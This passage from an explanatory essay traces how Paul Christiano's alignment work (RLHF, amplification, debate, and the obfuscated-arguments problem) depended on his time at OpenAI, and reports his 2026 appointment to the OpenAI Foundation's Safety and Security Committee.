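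In a reply that is almost certainly his, since it defends his earlier position, Christiano named John Schulman as someone who would have used RLHF or something equally good for ChatGPT anyway. Schulman also worked at OpenAI, so while his example suggests that RLHF didn't depend on Christiano, it doesn't show whether RLHF depended on the company.

Amplification would exist without OpenAI, because Christiano had already published it. He would probably have kept developing the theory with small grants, and someone else could have run the 2018 puzzle experiments. Ought, funded mostly by philanthropy, tested decomposition on people. The book project would have had to wait for another organisation that had a large enough model and was willing to take the time to train labellers.

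That delay might not have done much harm. The same reply acknowledges an earlier prediction that debate and decomposition would start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and that this was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most attempts to go beyond RLHF worked poorly with GPT-3 and got better later, so researchers could have waited and spent the time on methods suited to small models. Christiano argues against waiting in his essay because teams learn to build complicated methods by first building simple ones, and because people take a predicted failure more seriously when a working system exists.

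Christiano's four years at OpenAI also left him less time for theory. ARC's main problem was already visible in his 2016 essay on informed oversight. Without those years he might have returned to it sooner, but he might also have understood real training less well when he did. He told Patel that building simple systems and fixing what goes wrong had made him better informed about what can work in machine learning.

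Debate is more likely to have depended on OpenAI. The ingredients were available elsewhere, since AlphaGo was public and Christiano had argued for debates in 2015, but Irving turned them into a training game while talking to Christiano. The two could have met at another host, most plausibly DeepMind, which had co-developed RLHF and where Leike was working on recursive reward modelling in 2018. By Christiano's account, though, experimental alignment work was still undeveloped in 2017, so there weren't many places where both men could have found jobs doing it. Somebody would probably have proposed an adversarial method of oversight within a few years, but the same proposal, with the same analogy to complexity theory, is much less likely to have appeared in 2018.

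Without Barnes's experiments with people, the obfuscated-arguments problem might have taken longer to find. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it is easy to write down a theoretical model of the problem, but that Barnes found it through experiments and he didn't fully understand it himself until a couple of years before the interview. Anyone who studied debaters with limited computing power would probably have come across it eventually. DeepMind's theorists did study such debaters in 2023, but Barnes and Christiano had already given them a strong reason to.

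### Christiano's return in 2026

Christiano's appointment in September 2026 gives him a role in overseeing OpenAI's safety practices, but no research team. He joins the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. The committee governs safety and security across the whole organisation, including the company. Axios reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but he is only an observer on the company's board.

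The OpenAI Foundation's announcement credits him with foundational work on RLHF and doesn't mention amplification or debate. The omission means little, because short announcements tend to mention an appointee's best-known work. But nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI plans to take up either proposal again. The reasons it gives for appointing him are his experience in government and his independence in judging whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

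Christiano's record at Anthropic suggests the same caution. When Patel interviewed him in 2023, he sat on the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually choose most of its board. Two competing companies have therefore wanted him in a supervisory role, which is evidence of his reputation but little evidence of whose methods they use.

The appointment shows that his relationship with OpenAI didn't end when he left in 2021. It may also make it harder for him to be an outside expert whom nobody sees as a company's partisan, as he described to TIME. He is still a government adviser, but in that job he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. In his statement on joining, he called alignment "a difficult technical problem" and didn't name a method for solving it.
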